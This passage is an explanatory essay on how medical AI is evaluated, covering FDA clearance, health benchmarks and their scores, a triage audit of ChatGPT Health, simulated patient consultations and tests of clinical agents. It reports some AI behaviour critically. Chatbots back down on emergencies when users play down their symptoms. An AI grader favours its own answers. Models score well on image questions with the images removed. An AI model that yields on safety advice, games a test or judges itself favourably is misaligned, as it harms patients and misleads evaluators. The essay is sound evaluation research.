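UpDoc's clearance created no such controls. It fell under the existing regulation for calculators, which, as Innolitics points out, consists of little more than a definition. A competitor can now name UpDoc as its predicate. It can learn from the file that the FDA accepted usability studies and software documents, without a clinical study, as sufficient evidence for a conversational product with fixed dosing rules. The competitor may reasonably plan to submit the same kinds of evidence.

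Neither the competitor nor a hospital can tell from the file whether that was enough. To judge this, someone would have to compare what patients told UpDoc with what it recorded, then check whether they reached the right dose sooner and without more episodes of low blood sugar. UpDoc says it has begun deploying the product at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health, so those hospitals could soon be able to check. Nothing in the public clearance documents requires them to publish the results.

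## Benchmarks: what a score on fixed medical cases shows

The FDA's public documents include no figure for how often UpDoc misunderstands a patient. Figures for general language models are much easier to find, and most come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. It needs no patients, and a company can run each new model on the same cases and compare its score with the previous model's.

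### How the tests work

Early medical benchmarks counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The best models now score around 90% or higher on these, according to the Google Research paper *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The exams are close to saturated, meaning that the leading systems' scores are so high that they hardly differ.

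HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has the model write a reply instead of choosing one. For each of its 5,000 conversations, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that the 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A grader checks the model's reply against each criterion and adds up the points.

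For our 58-year-old man with pressure in his chest, the rubric might give ten points for telling him to call an ambulance, and five each for asking about other symptoms, explaining the possible causes and using plain language. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance gets 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. HealthBench's scoring is compensatory, meaning that good marks on some criteria can make up for a failure on another. Someone who sees only the average can't tell whether a model lost points for its tone or for leaving out the ambulance.

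In April 2026 OpenAI added *HealthBench Professional*, a version for clinicians. According to its abstract, physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product, and covered advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on this benchmark, reports that OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 conversations. The selection favours informative cases and includes adversarial ones, so the score doesn't estimate how well a model handles an ordinary day's questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark also adjusts scores for length, because automated graders can give long replies higher scores.

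MedHELM, a suite of tests that Suhana Bedi and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of work, from writing notes to hospital administration. Its scores don't establish that models are weakest where the stakes are highest, though *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence of this. The lowest scores are for administrative work, which is rarely the most dangerous work in a hospital, and 0.6 on one kind of task isn't necessarily worse than 0.8 on another with a different scoring rule.

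NOHARM is a safety audit based on electronic consultations, in which one doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. It considers how severe an error's consequences could be. Bergamaschi and colleagues build on this idea. Their grader sorts each management plan into one of four levels, from acceptable to a major deviation from the guidance, and checks for major deviations first. On such a scale, a reply that left out the ambulance could fail however good the rest was.

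### Recent scores

The HealthBench Professional scores in the table are from the test's launch, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The last row is from the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines several tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm.

| Test | Date | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing-exam questions | 2026 | Best models near or above 90% |
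| MedHELM (0 to 1) | 2025 | Documentation 0.74–0.85; clinical decision support 0.61–0.76; administration and workflow 0.53–0.63 |
| HealthBench Professional (0 to 100) | April 2026 | ChatGPT for Clinicians with GPT-5.4, 59.0; GPT-5.4 alone, 48.1; Claude Opus 4.7, 47.0; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43.8; physicians, 43.7; Grok 4.20, 36.1 |
| Healthcare & Medical Index | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 61; Claude Fable 5.1, 58; GPT-6 Astra, 52 |

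The physicians' score of 43.7 means that their replies earned less than half of the available points, not that they were wrong more than half the time. A doctor who gives a colleague the right drug and dose may leave out several caveats that the rubric rewards.

OpenAI's product has the top score on OpenAI's test, 11 points above the same model without the clinical set-up. Some of that lead may be real, but physicians wrote the test conversations with that product, and *MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also supplies the benchmark. *MDIA* also reports that in 115 of the 525 cases the user sends a second message, and OpenAI's published code for running the test gives the model only the last one, without the context that the rubric assumes. Two teams could therefore report different scores for the same model on the same cases.

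Artificial Analysis does not sell a competing model, but its index is only partly medical. The score also includes general tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

### Who does the grading

Checking tens of thousands of criteria by hand for each new model would be slow and expensive, so most large benchmarks use a language model as the grader. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also made. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that the grader's judgements matched doctors' about as often as doctors' matched each other's. That level of agreement seems good enough for a narrow question, such as whether a reply mentions an ambulance.

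Judging which of two answers is better overall is harder. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, gave the same pairs of answers to physicians and to three language models, without a rubric. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians and −1 the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20. Pooling the three gave −0.07. These figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank, but they do not support the common hope that combining several models' judgments will cancel out their individual biases.

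In the Google study, a Gemini model wrote 3,200 core cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Another Gemini model graded the answers, and the systems tested were also Gemini models. The team calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings on 200 cases, but an error could still go unnoticed if all these models misinterpreted a piece of guidance in the same way.

### Why a good score doesn't establish readiness

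*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that benchmarks should only be a way to find promising systems, never a reason to put one into use. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on old data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. This can happen for several separate reasons.

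Test cases are tidier than real ones. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, estimated the effect of this using data from an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public consulted language models about medical scenarios. When doctors wrote complete descriptions of the cases, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. The figure fell to 83% with descriptions in patients' own words, and to 64% in conversations of several messages. Raman and colleagues say such losses come from "task assumptions", which a better benchmark could remove by using realistic conversations.

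The mix of cases also differs, which changes the share of alarms that are correct, as with the tool used in two clinics. Suppose a triage tool, which decides how urgently someone needs care, flags 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of all other cases (its specificity). Its maker tests it on 1,000 cases, half of them emergencies, and then releases it to the public, where 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency.

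| | Test: 500 emergencies in 1,000 cases | Public use: 20 emergencies in 1,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Emergencies missed | 50 | 2 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 18 of 116 (about 16%) |

Nothing has to drift for this to happen. In public use, five in six of the tool's alarms are false from the first day.

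Real test sets do contain a high share of emergencies. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, 406 of the 770 cases were urgent. The system missed 28 of these and sent at most 17 of the other 364 to immediate care, so about 96% of its alarms were right. Users would see a lower share of correct alarms if emergencies were rarer. With the same error rates and 20 emergencies among 1,000 users, fewer than a third of its alarms would be right. Including many urgent cases still makes sense because with only 20, a single miss would change the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.

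The user is also missing from most benchmarks. In the Bean experiment, participants had to name the condition themselves after talking to the model, and only 34% of their answers were right. Raman and colleagues attribute the drop from 64% to 34% to "outcome assumptions", chiefly that people will use what the model tells them. No set of fixed cases can test that assumption. The split of 31 points lost to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions is approximate, because the 30 points are the remainder and include anything the earlier steps failed to capture.

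Even a test that included users could measure the wrong thing, because rubric points and correct diagnoses are proxies for whether patients do better. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers thought well of notes written with a language model's help, but became no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them.

Finally, a public test gets less informative with time. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. A high score on a test contaminated in this way may reflect memory. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has warned of contamination and of developers who tune a model to a particular test. Desikan and colleagues cite a review of 53 medical benchmarks in which 92% did nothing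 about contamination, though this doesn't prove that any model had seen the questions.

A model can also do well by exploiting clues in the questions. Tobey and colleagues describe a Microsoft Research study in which six leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers had removed the images.

Keeping the cases secret and regularly writing new ones would both help against contamination. The Google team's automated method makes new cases easier to produce and can reflect changes in medical advice. Without such updates, a model may lose marks for giving current advice. On cases about recently updated guidance, letting the models search the web raised their adherence by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 on the core cases.

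Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a card stating who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, how many messages each conversation has, who makes the final decision and what counts as success. A hospital could then mark which of these conditions hold for its own patients. When the team filled in a card for the Bean benchmark, almost none of the conditions held. The cards would cost little, and a hospital manager could use one without knowing any statistics.

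### The audit of ChatGPT Health

Most benchmarks test a model, but the public uses a product, which may add instructions and safeguards. A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested one such product, ChatGPT Health, within days of its launch on 7 January 2026 (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

The team wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results, which made 60 short cases. Every case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something like lack of insurance stood in the way of care. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency for each of the 960 messages, and three physicians had decided beforehand which levels were acceptable. Half of the cases had a single right answer.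 The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives these results for them:

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
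| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The product over-triaged in 83 of the 128 responses for people who could have stayed at home, but mostly by one level, and it sent none of them to an emergency department. The 33 under-triaged emergencies are more worrying because in each one the product advised a patient who needed emergency care to see a doctor within a day or two.

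But all 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which the product under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it under-triaged in 5 of 32. The team also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including these lowers the under-triage rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Both figures depend on which emergencies the team chose to write, so neither is the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

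In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few errors to rule one out.

They also found that a banner offering help in a suicidal crisis appeared unpredictably. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when he added normal laboratory results. It appeared in only four of the 14 cases of suicidal thoughts.

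Some of the triage errors may come from the way the team asked. The prompt told the product to choose one letter, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models and varied the format. On the four emergency cases, which are the two scenarios with and without objective findings, the models under-triaged as follows:

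| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The AI graders had classed every free-text miss in the last row as "within 24–48 hours". Typically, the model had told the patient to be seen that same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or the symptoms got worse. About 60% of free-text answers to the rewritten cases were conditional like this. The four-level scale has no category for conditional answers, and a single-message test doesn't include the patient's reply. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, so part of the apparent error is disagreement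 between doctors.

This criticism doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was unavailable in their region. Conditional advice is safe only if the patient can check the reading and acts on it. The answer format was the same with and without the laboratory results, so it can't explain the banner either. The audit gives good reason to distrust the product's crisis safeguard as it was in January 2026 and to examine emergencies that develop gradually more closely, but its 52% should not be used as a failure rate.

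Tests of newer models have found lower rates, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered respiratory questions, found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk cases for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 missed emergencies. The chatbot had rated its confidence as high in all of them, so asking how sure it was would not have alerted a user to the bad advice.

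### Questions that clinicians really ask

Collecting test cases from practice can make them more realistic. Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, in one week of June 2026. They compared the tool's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A group of 149 practising physicians judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each answer.

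The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude −2, Gemini −2 and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although outside researchers agreed the plan and did the analysis. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and about 1% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, which it had not supplied. Feng and colleagues also mention a study that used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT accounts and found the opposite, with general models ahead of specialised tools. Both results fit the idea that a tool does best on the kinds of questions its users ask, so a hospital should probably test with questions from its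 own staff.

The method would have limits even without these conflicts. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is enough to notice a familiar mistake but hardly enough to check a reference. Feng and colleagues left out follow-up questions, so the test covers only the start of each exchange. A physician's preference for one answer over another also doesn't show that either is safe.

### Screening, and the case for public benchmarks

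Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these objections. A clinical trial takes months, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results are out. A benchmark can be rerun on the new model before patients use it. OpenAI does this with its own models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, did substantially better on the company's health tests than the March version. UpDoc's approved plan for future changes has no category for a new language model. If the company wanted to switch, a fixed set of patient conversations would be an obvious first check.

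Benchmarks can also rule products out without putting patients at risk. The symptom-guidance system's makers set their pass marks before testing it on 770 cases. To pass, they had to show with 95% confidence that the system under-triaged fewer than 5% of urgent cases. It under-triaged 6.9%, and it also missed a second pass mark for less urgent cases.

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wants regulators to rely much more on this kind of evidence. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (Obermeyer, 2025), he told Congress that public benchmarks had kept AI developers honest and driven progress, while FDA review was opaque and could cost an applicant nearly $1 million. He proposed that the FDA, or professional societies working with it, measure how well a system predicts what it claims to predict, using data that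 represent the whole population and are new to the system. In practice, this would mean publishing the scores but not the cases, which would also solve much of the contamination problem.

Obermeyer has a disclosed interest in the outcome because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which is building an evaluation service of this kind with the American Heart Association. But his argument is strong for the products he has in mind. His own system predicts sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram, and health records show who later died, so a hidden set of recordings can test its predictions fairly. He adds in a footnote that measuring a tool's effect on patients' health still requires a randomised trial.

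The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because no single later event proves a reply right and what the patient writes next depends on the reply. A chatbot benchmark needs care even when it is used to screen out bad systems. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma case 50 times. It recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter. A regulator that used only the letter format would have failed the model for advice that it gave correctly in free text.

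## Simulated consultations: testing a whole conversation

Many of the models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested told the patient to check something first. Seeing what a model does with the patient's answer requires a multi-turn test, a conversation in which each reply affects what comes next.

Holding a conversation requires skills that giving a single answer doesn't. Patients rarely know which facts matter, so the system has to notice what is missing and ask for it. It has to remember at the eighth message what the patient said in the second. It has to drop its first idea if a new fact contradicts it, and escalate as soon as it knows enough. It also has to word its questions well, because a patient who answers "no" to "Any other symptoms?" may say "yes" to "Does your arm ache?"

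This is why a tester can't simply give a new model the patient's half of an old conversation. Suppose a doctor asked how long the pain had lasted and the patient said, "Since Tuesday." If the new model asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, the recorded reply is still "Since Tuesday." *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on 2,437 real threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer questions. By the third answer, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its initial performance and Claude Haiku 27.5%. Using real questions is valuable, but the patients wrote their follow-ups to a physician and might have asked something else if the first answer had been different.

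### How a simulated consultation works

Most new tests therefore use a patient who can respond, usually a second language model. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into consultations in this way:

1. They put the facts of each case into a hidden file with 24 fields. GPT-4o made the first draft and three resident physicians corrected it.
2. A language model played the patient. It had the file without the diagnosis, answered only from that, and said it wasn't sure when the file had no answer. The team could vary its education, fluency, occupation and mood without changing the medical facts.
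3. The model under test played the doctor. It saw a brief extract from the chart and had to ask for the rest. It could give a diagnosis whenever it liked, and had to stop after 20 turns.
4. Another model compared the diagnosis with the right one and examined the transcript, for example to see how much of the file the "doctor" had uncovered.

A test of escalation also has to record when each fact came out. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) bases simulated triage conversations on the records of 4,041 emergency department cases. It separates what the nurse could see at the start from what the patient could report, and hides later events from both. Its software logs the turn at which the patient first discloses each fact, so a grader can tell whether the system already had the information it needed. Similarly, *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives a system no credit for a good question if it asks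 after booking the appointment or sending the patient to hospital.

The patient can also be played by an actor. Medical schools have long used actors to train and examine students. Actors cost more and need training, but they have faces and voices. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) used them to compare AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, with primary care physicians. In the pilot, the physicians scored 26% on perception and examination when they could only type, and 55% with sound and video. AMIE's score rose from 43% to 70%. The pilot was small, but the improvement is unsurprising. A text-only simulation can be a fair test of a text-only chatbot even though it leaves out signs that a doctor in the room would see.

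### An escalation that comes too late

In an invented case, a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant tells an app that she has had a headache since the morning and asks which painkiller is safe. The app says that paracetamol is the usual choice in pregnancy and asks her to write again if it doesn't help. Two hours later she writes that it hasn't helped, and that her rings have felt tight since yesterday. The app says that swelling is common in late pregnancy, suggests taking the rings off while she still can, and asks how she slept. She says she slept badly and is now seeing sparkly spots. The app asks whether she gets migraines, which can cause such spots, and she says she never has. It asks whether anyone has checked her blood pressure lately, and she says it was a little high last week. The app then tells her that these symptoms together could be pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition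 that can lead to seizures, and that she must go to the maternity unit now.

Each reply is a defensible answer to the message before it. Swelling is common in late pregnancy, migraines cause visual disturbances, and the question about blood pressure is a good one. A grader who saw one message and one reply at a time could pass all five, and would probably give the last the highest mark. But a headache that paracetamol didn't relieve, together with sudden swelling, was reason enough to have her blood pressure checked that day. The app had no good reason to keep chatting after the spots appeared, yet it didn't escalate until two replies later, three after the first clear warning.

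A system can also judge the urgency correctly at first and then change its answer later in the conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation with three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. The chatbots recognised emergencies in the early turns, but backed down when the user minimised the symptoms without adding new facts. One agreed with a user who was 32 weeks pregnant that a baby moving less "can be normal". Grading only the first reply would have missed this. The examples are serious, even though two authors work for UserTrace, which offers this kind of testing, and so have an interest in finding such failures.

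### Scores in conversation

Mohamed's team gave each model the complete file in one message, then made it gather the facts through conversation. All 15 models did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 percentage points. *KlinikeBench* (2026) made a similar comparison on 333 tasks with some newer models, with mixed results. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| Test | Model | One message | Conversation |
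| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| Mohamed and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% |
| *KlinikeBench* | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 63.9% | 29.4% |
| *KlinikeBench* | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 64.2% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.4, however, did 12.9 points better in the *KlinikeBench* conversations than with a single message. This does little to contradict the first test, in which the single message contained everything the model could find out, so a conversation could hardly improve on it. *Hx2Dx* (2026), which also pairs each conversation with a complete written version, treats the written score as an upper bound for this reason. The single message in *KlinikeBench* held only the intake information, such as the main complaint and medical history, so a model that interviewed well could learn more. The two DeepSeek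 models scored level with a single message but 11 points apart in conversation, a gap that their single-message scores could not have predicted.

The drop in the first test didn't happen just because the task was impossible. Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 difficult cases and got 48% right, while five models averaged 27%. The physicians also needed fewer turns, about seven compared with the models' twelve. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

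Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed consultations. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that would have settled the case. In 40%, it hedged or talked generally about further tests, even though the reviewers thought it had enough information. I am less sure that all of the second group were medical failures. A doctor who says "it could be either of these, and you need an X-ray" may be doing her job, but the test gives credit only for a named diagnosis.

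Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, studied when models commit to an answer. They cut 1,035 cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time, with no patient to question. When the models knew the question from the start, more than 55% of their answers came within the first two turns, although they were told to wait until they had enough information. On one set of 600 cases, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% when it saw the whole case at once. With the case in pieces, its first answers were right only 76.5% of the time, but it corrected most of its mistakes and finished at 94.8%. When the question was held back until the last turn, it scored 95.0%, so it could combine scattered facts, and its problem was answering too soon. A later correction restores the score in an exam, but a patient may have closed the app before it appears.

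Judging urgency seems to be harder. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 475 conversations between nurses and patients. The models judged how urgent each case was at five points in the conversation. On a scale where 0 means agreement with the correct level was no better than chance and 1 means it was perfect, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a completed hospital record. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and reading further hardly helped. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient says why she has come, changed the scores, but removing later parts made almost no difference.

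The team then let the models choose when to decide. On 50 of the conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while three emergency clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943 and tended to wait longer before deciding. Claude and GPT could list warning signs from the later evidence when asked, but the models' urgency ratings did not improve as that evidence came in.

These are the most worrying figures of the group, but the transcripts were fixed, so the study tested how models use answers, not whether they ask for them. The clinicians' near-perfect scores also suggest that the conversations were tidier than real ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which about a third met the researchers' definition of mistriage.

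### How simulated patients differ from people

Simulated consultations depend on the AI patient being believable, but there is little direct evidence about whether it is. Privacy rules prevent researchers from seeing most real consultations, so they usually compare AI patients with actors.

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the questions put to actors playing patients in 21 consultations about breathing problems. Most models conveyed broadly similar information, but the actors used about 13 words per reply, while several models used between 36 and 41 and one used 90. Every model used fewer fillers and hesitations than the actors. Every model also kept more closely to the question, whereas real patients digress and sometimes reveal important facts when they do.

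The best comparison with ordinary people comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, so this problem may not disappear as models improve. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the agent was responsible for 49% of failures with simulated users, whereas 62% of failures with real people came from the users themselves.

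None of those people was ill or frightened. Still, a simulator that includes every detail in its first message would make late escalation hard to detect, because the system would never have to ask for the decisive fact. Mittal and colleagues tried to prevent this by making their simulated users reluctant and vague. Local staff who ran the chatbots compared the results with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they found the results representative.

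Instructions to simulated users don't always work. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Clinicians who read its 90 simulated conversations found the users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, though less realistic in how they communicated. The designers had told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression of that openness matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings. This matters because a chatbot is most likely to miss the risk in users who say little.

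Mohamed and colleagues showed that replacing one AI patient with another changed accuracy by no more than two points. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but all three simulators could differ from real patients in the same way. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) has a more useful design. It ran the same 60 scenarios with clinicians playing the patient and with an AI patient, and compared human with AI raters, to see how each substitution affected the measured improvement. It still didn't include real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that a version of AMIE adapted partly through simulated dialogues later interviewed real clinic patients, and no interview had to be stopped for safety reasons, but one good outcome doesn't validate the simulation.

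### Whether AI graders agree with clinicians

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 90 of 100 conversations are safe, a grader that passes all of them agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time but finds none of the dangerous ones. Researchers also report agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), raw agreement was 0.80 but corrected agreement was only 0.59.

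AI graders do best on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a grader matched trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 separate rubric items, although all the answers came from one model. Broad judgments are harder to make, even for people. The physicians in *DischargeBench* (2026) agreed that most of the conversations were good but couldn't reliably rank them.

On VERA-MH, individual clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 after correction, and the main AI grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But the four AI graders that Bentley and colleagues tried missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings where the clinicians' consensus was a high potential for harm. The researchers and the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, so an outside check would be worth having. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that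 an earlier version of the grader did much worse, rating 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for clinicians. Anyone who changes the grader or its instructions has to check it again.

Some disagreements are about medicine rather than what the model said. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review 15 disputed answers. The physician agreed with at least one of the two AI graders about what the model had recommended in all 15, but judged the urgency of the case within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. This suggests using an AI grader to find the message in which the app first told the pregnant woman to go to hospital, and having clinicians decide beforehand by which message that advice had to come.

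### What a standard would have to fix in advance

A company that can choose the cases, the length of the conversations, the number of runs and the pass mark after seeing its results can make almost any system pass. A regulator that wanted to rely on simulated consultations would have to set all four in advance.

The case mix needs emergencies that are obvious from the start, emergencies that emerge slowly, and harmless cases that resemble them. Without the harmless cases, an app could pass by sending everybody to hospital. The patients should also vary in how they talk. In Mohamed and colleagues' simulated consultations, accuracy was seven or eight points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated, though the medical facts were identical. Simulators can fail to follow instructions, so someone has to check that the finished conversations have the intended variety.

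The limit on a conversation's length affects the score, but a longer limit doesn't always raise it. On *KlinikeBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 28% of tasks with a limit of 32 steps and 36% with no limit. Claude Opus 5 passed 34% and 38%, but did best, at 40%, with a limit in between. The limit should reflect how long people really use the product. How the conversation ends also matters. Bentley and colleagues stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words, but always let the chatbot have the last word so that it could respond to a late disclosure. Rules about style also need an order of priority. *TeleMedBench* (2026) normally allows one main question per turn, but lets the system check up to four warning signs together if it suspects an emergency.

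Testers need to run each case repeatedly because the same model can handle it differently each time. If a model escalates too late in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Five runs will show it at least once about 41% of the time, and 20 runs about 88%. If a system makes no such error in *n* independent conversations, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 60 conversations without an error, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300. VERA-MH's 90 conversations covered three chatbots, so a chatbot with no failures could still have had a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The conversations also have to cover many cases, because 300 runs of the pre-eclampsia case would not show how the model handles asthma.

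An app should not be able to pass by making up for a missed emergency with high marks for politeness. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores escalation from 1 to 5 but adds a separate flag for critical safety errors, which high marks elsewhere cannot cancel. In a conversation, that flag needs a deadline. In the pregnancy case, the deadline could be the app's reply to the message about the spots. But a deadline that starts only when the patient mentions a symptom would reward an app for never asking about it. Clinicians would also have to set a turn by which the app must have asked about her eyesight and blood pressure, whether or not she mentions them.

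## Tests of AI agents that use clinical software

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other software, such as a hospital's patient records, a dose calculator or an ordering system. It takes some actions itself, whereas the app's poor advice in the pregnancy case had no effect until the woman acted on it. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes such agents as performing complex, multistep tasks with minimal supervision.

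Suppose an agent handles blood results for a clinic, and a patient's potassium comes back low. The agent looks up her kidney function, calculates a dose, orders potassium tablets, books a repeat test and sends her a message. If it used last year's kidney result and her kidneys have since got much worse, the tablets could push her potassium dangerously high. A chatbot making the same mistake would have given a doctor bad advice to read, but the agent's order may reach the pharmacy before any doctor sees it. The next clinician to open the record may assume that a colleague had a reason for the prescription.

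### A test environment, step by step

Researchers test such agents on a copy of a records system. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built 100 tasks at Stanford from cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. A test runs like this:

1. The team starts a fresh records server with one patient's record on it, and deletes the server afterwards so that no run affects the next. The records come from real patients, but without their identities and with altered dates and values. Other environments use invented patients.
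2. The agent receives a written task. In one, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure, and asks whether her hydrocortisone dose is high enough. The agent must check her record, decide on the dose, refer her to a cardiologist and save a plan.
3. The agent has 14 tools. Some search the record, and others create orders, referrals, appointments or messages. It can't see the whole record at once, so it has to ask for each part.
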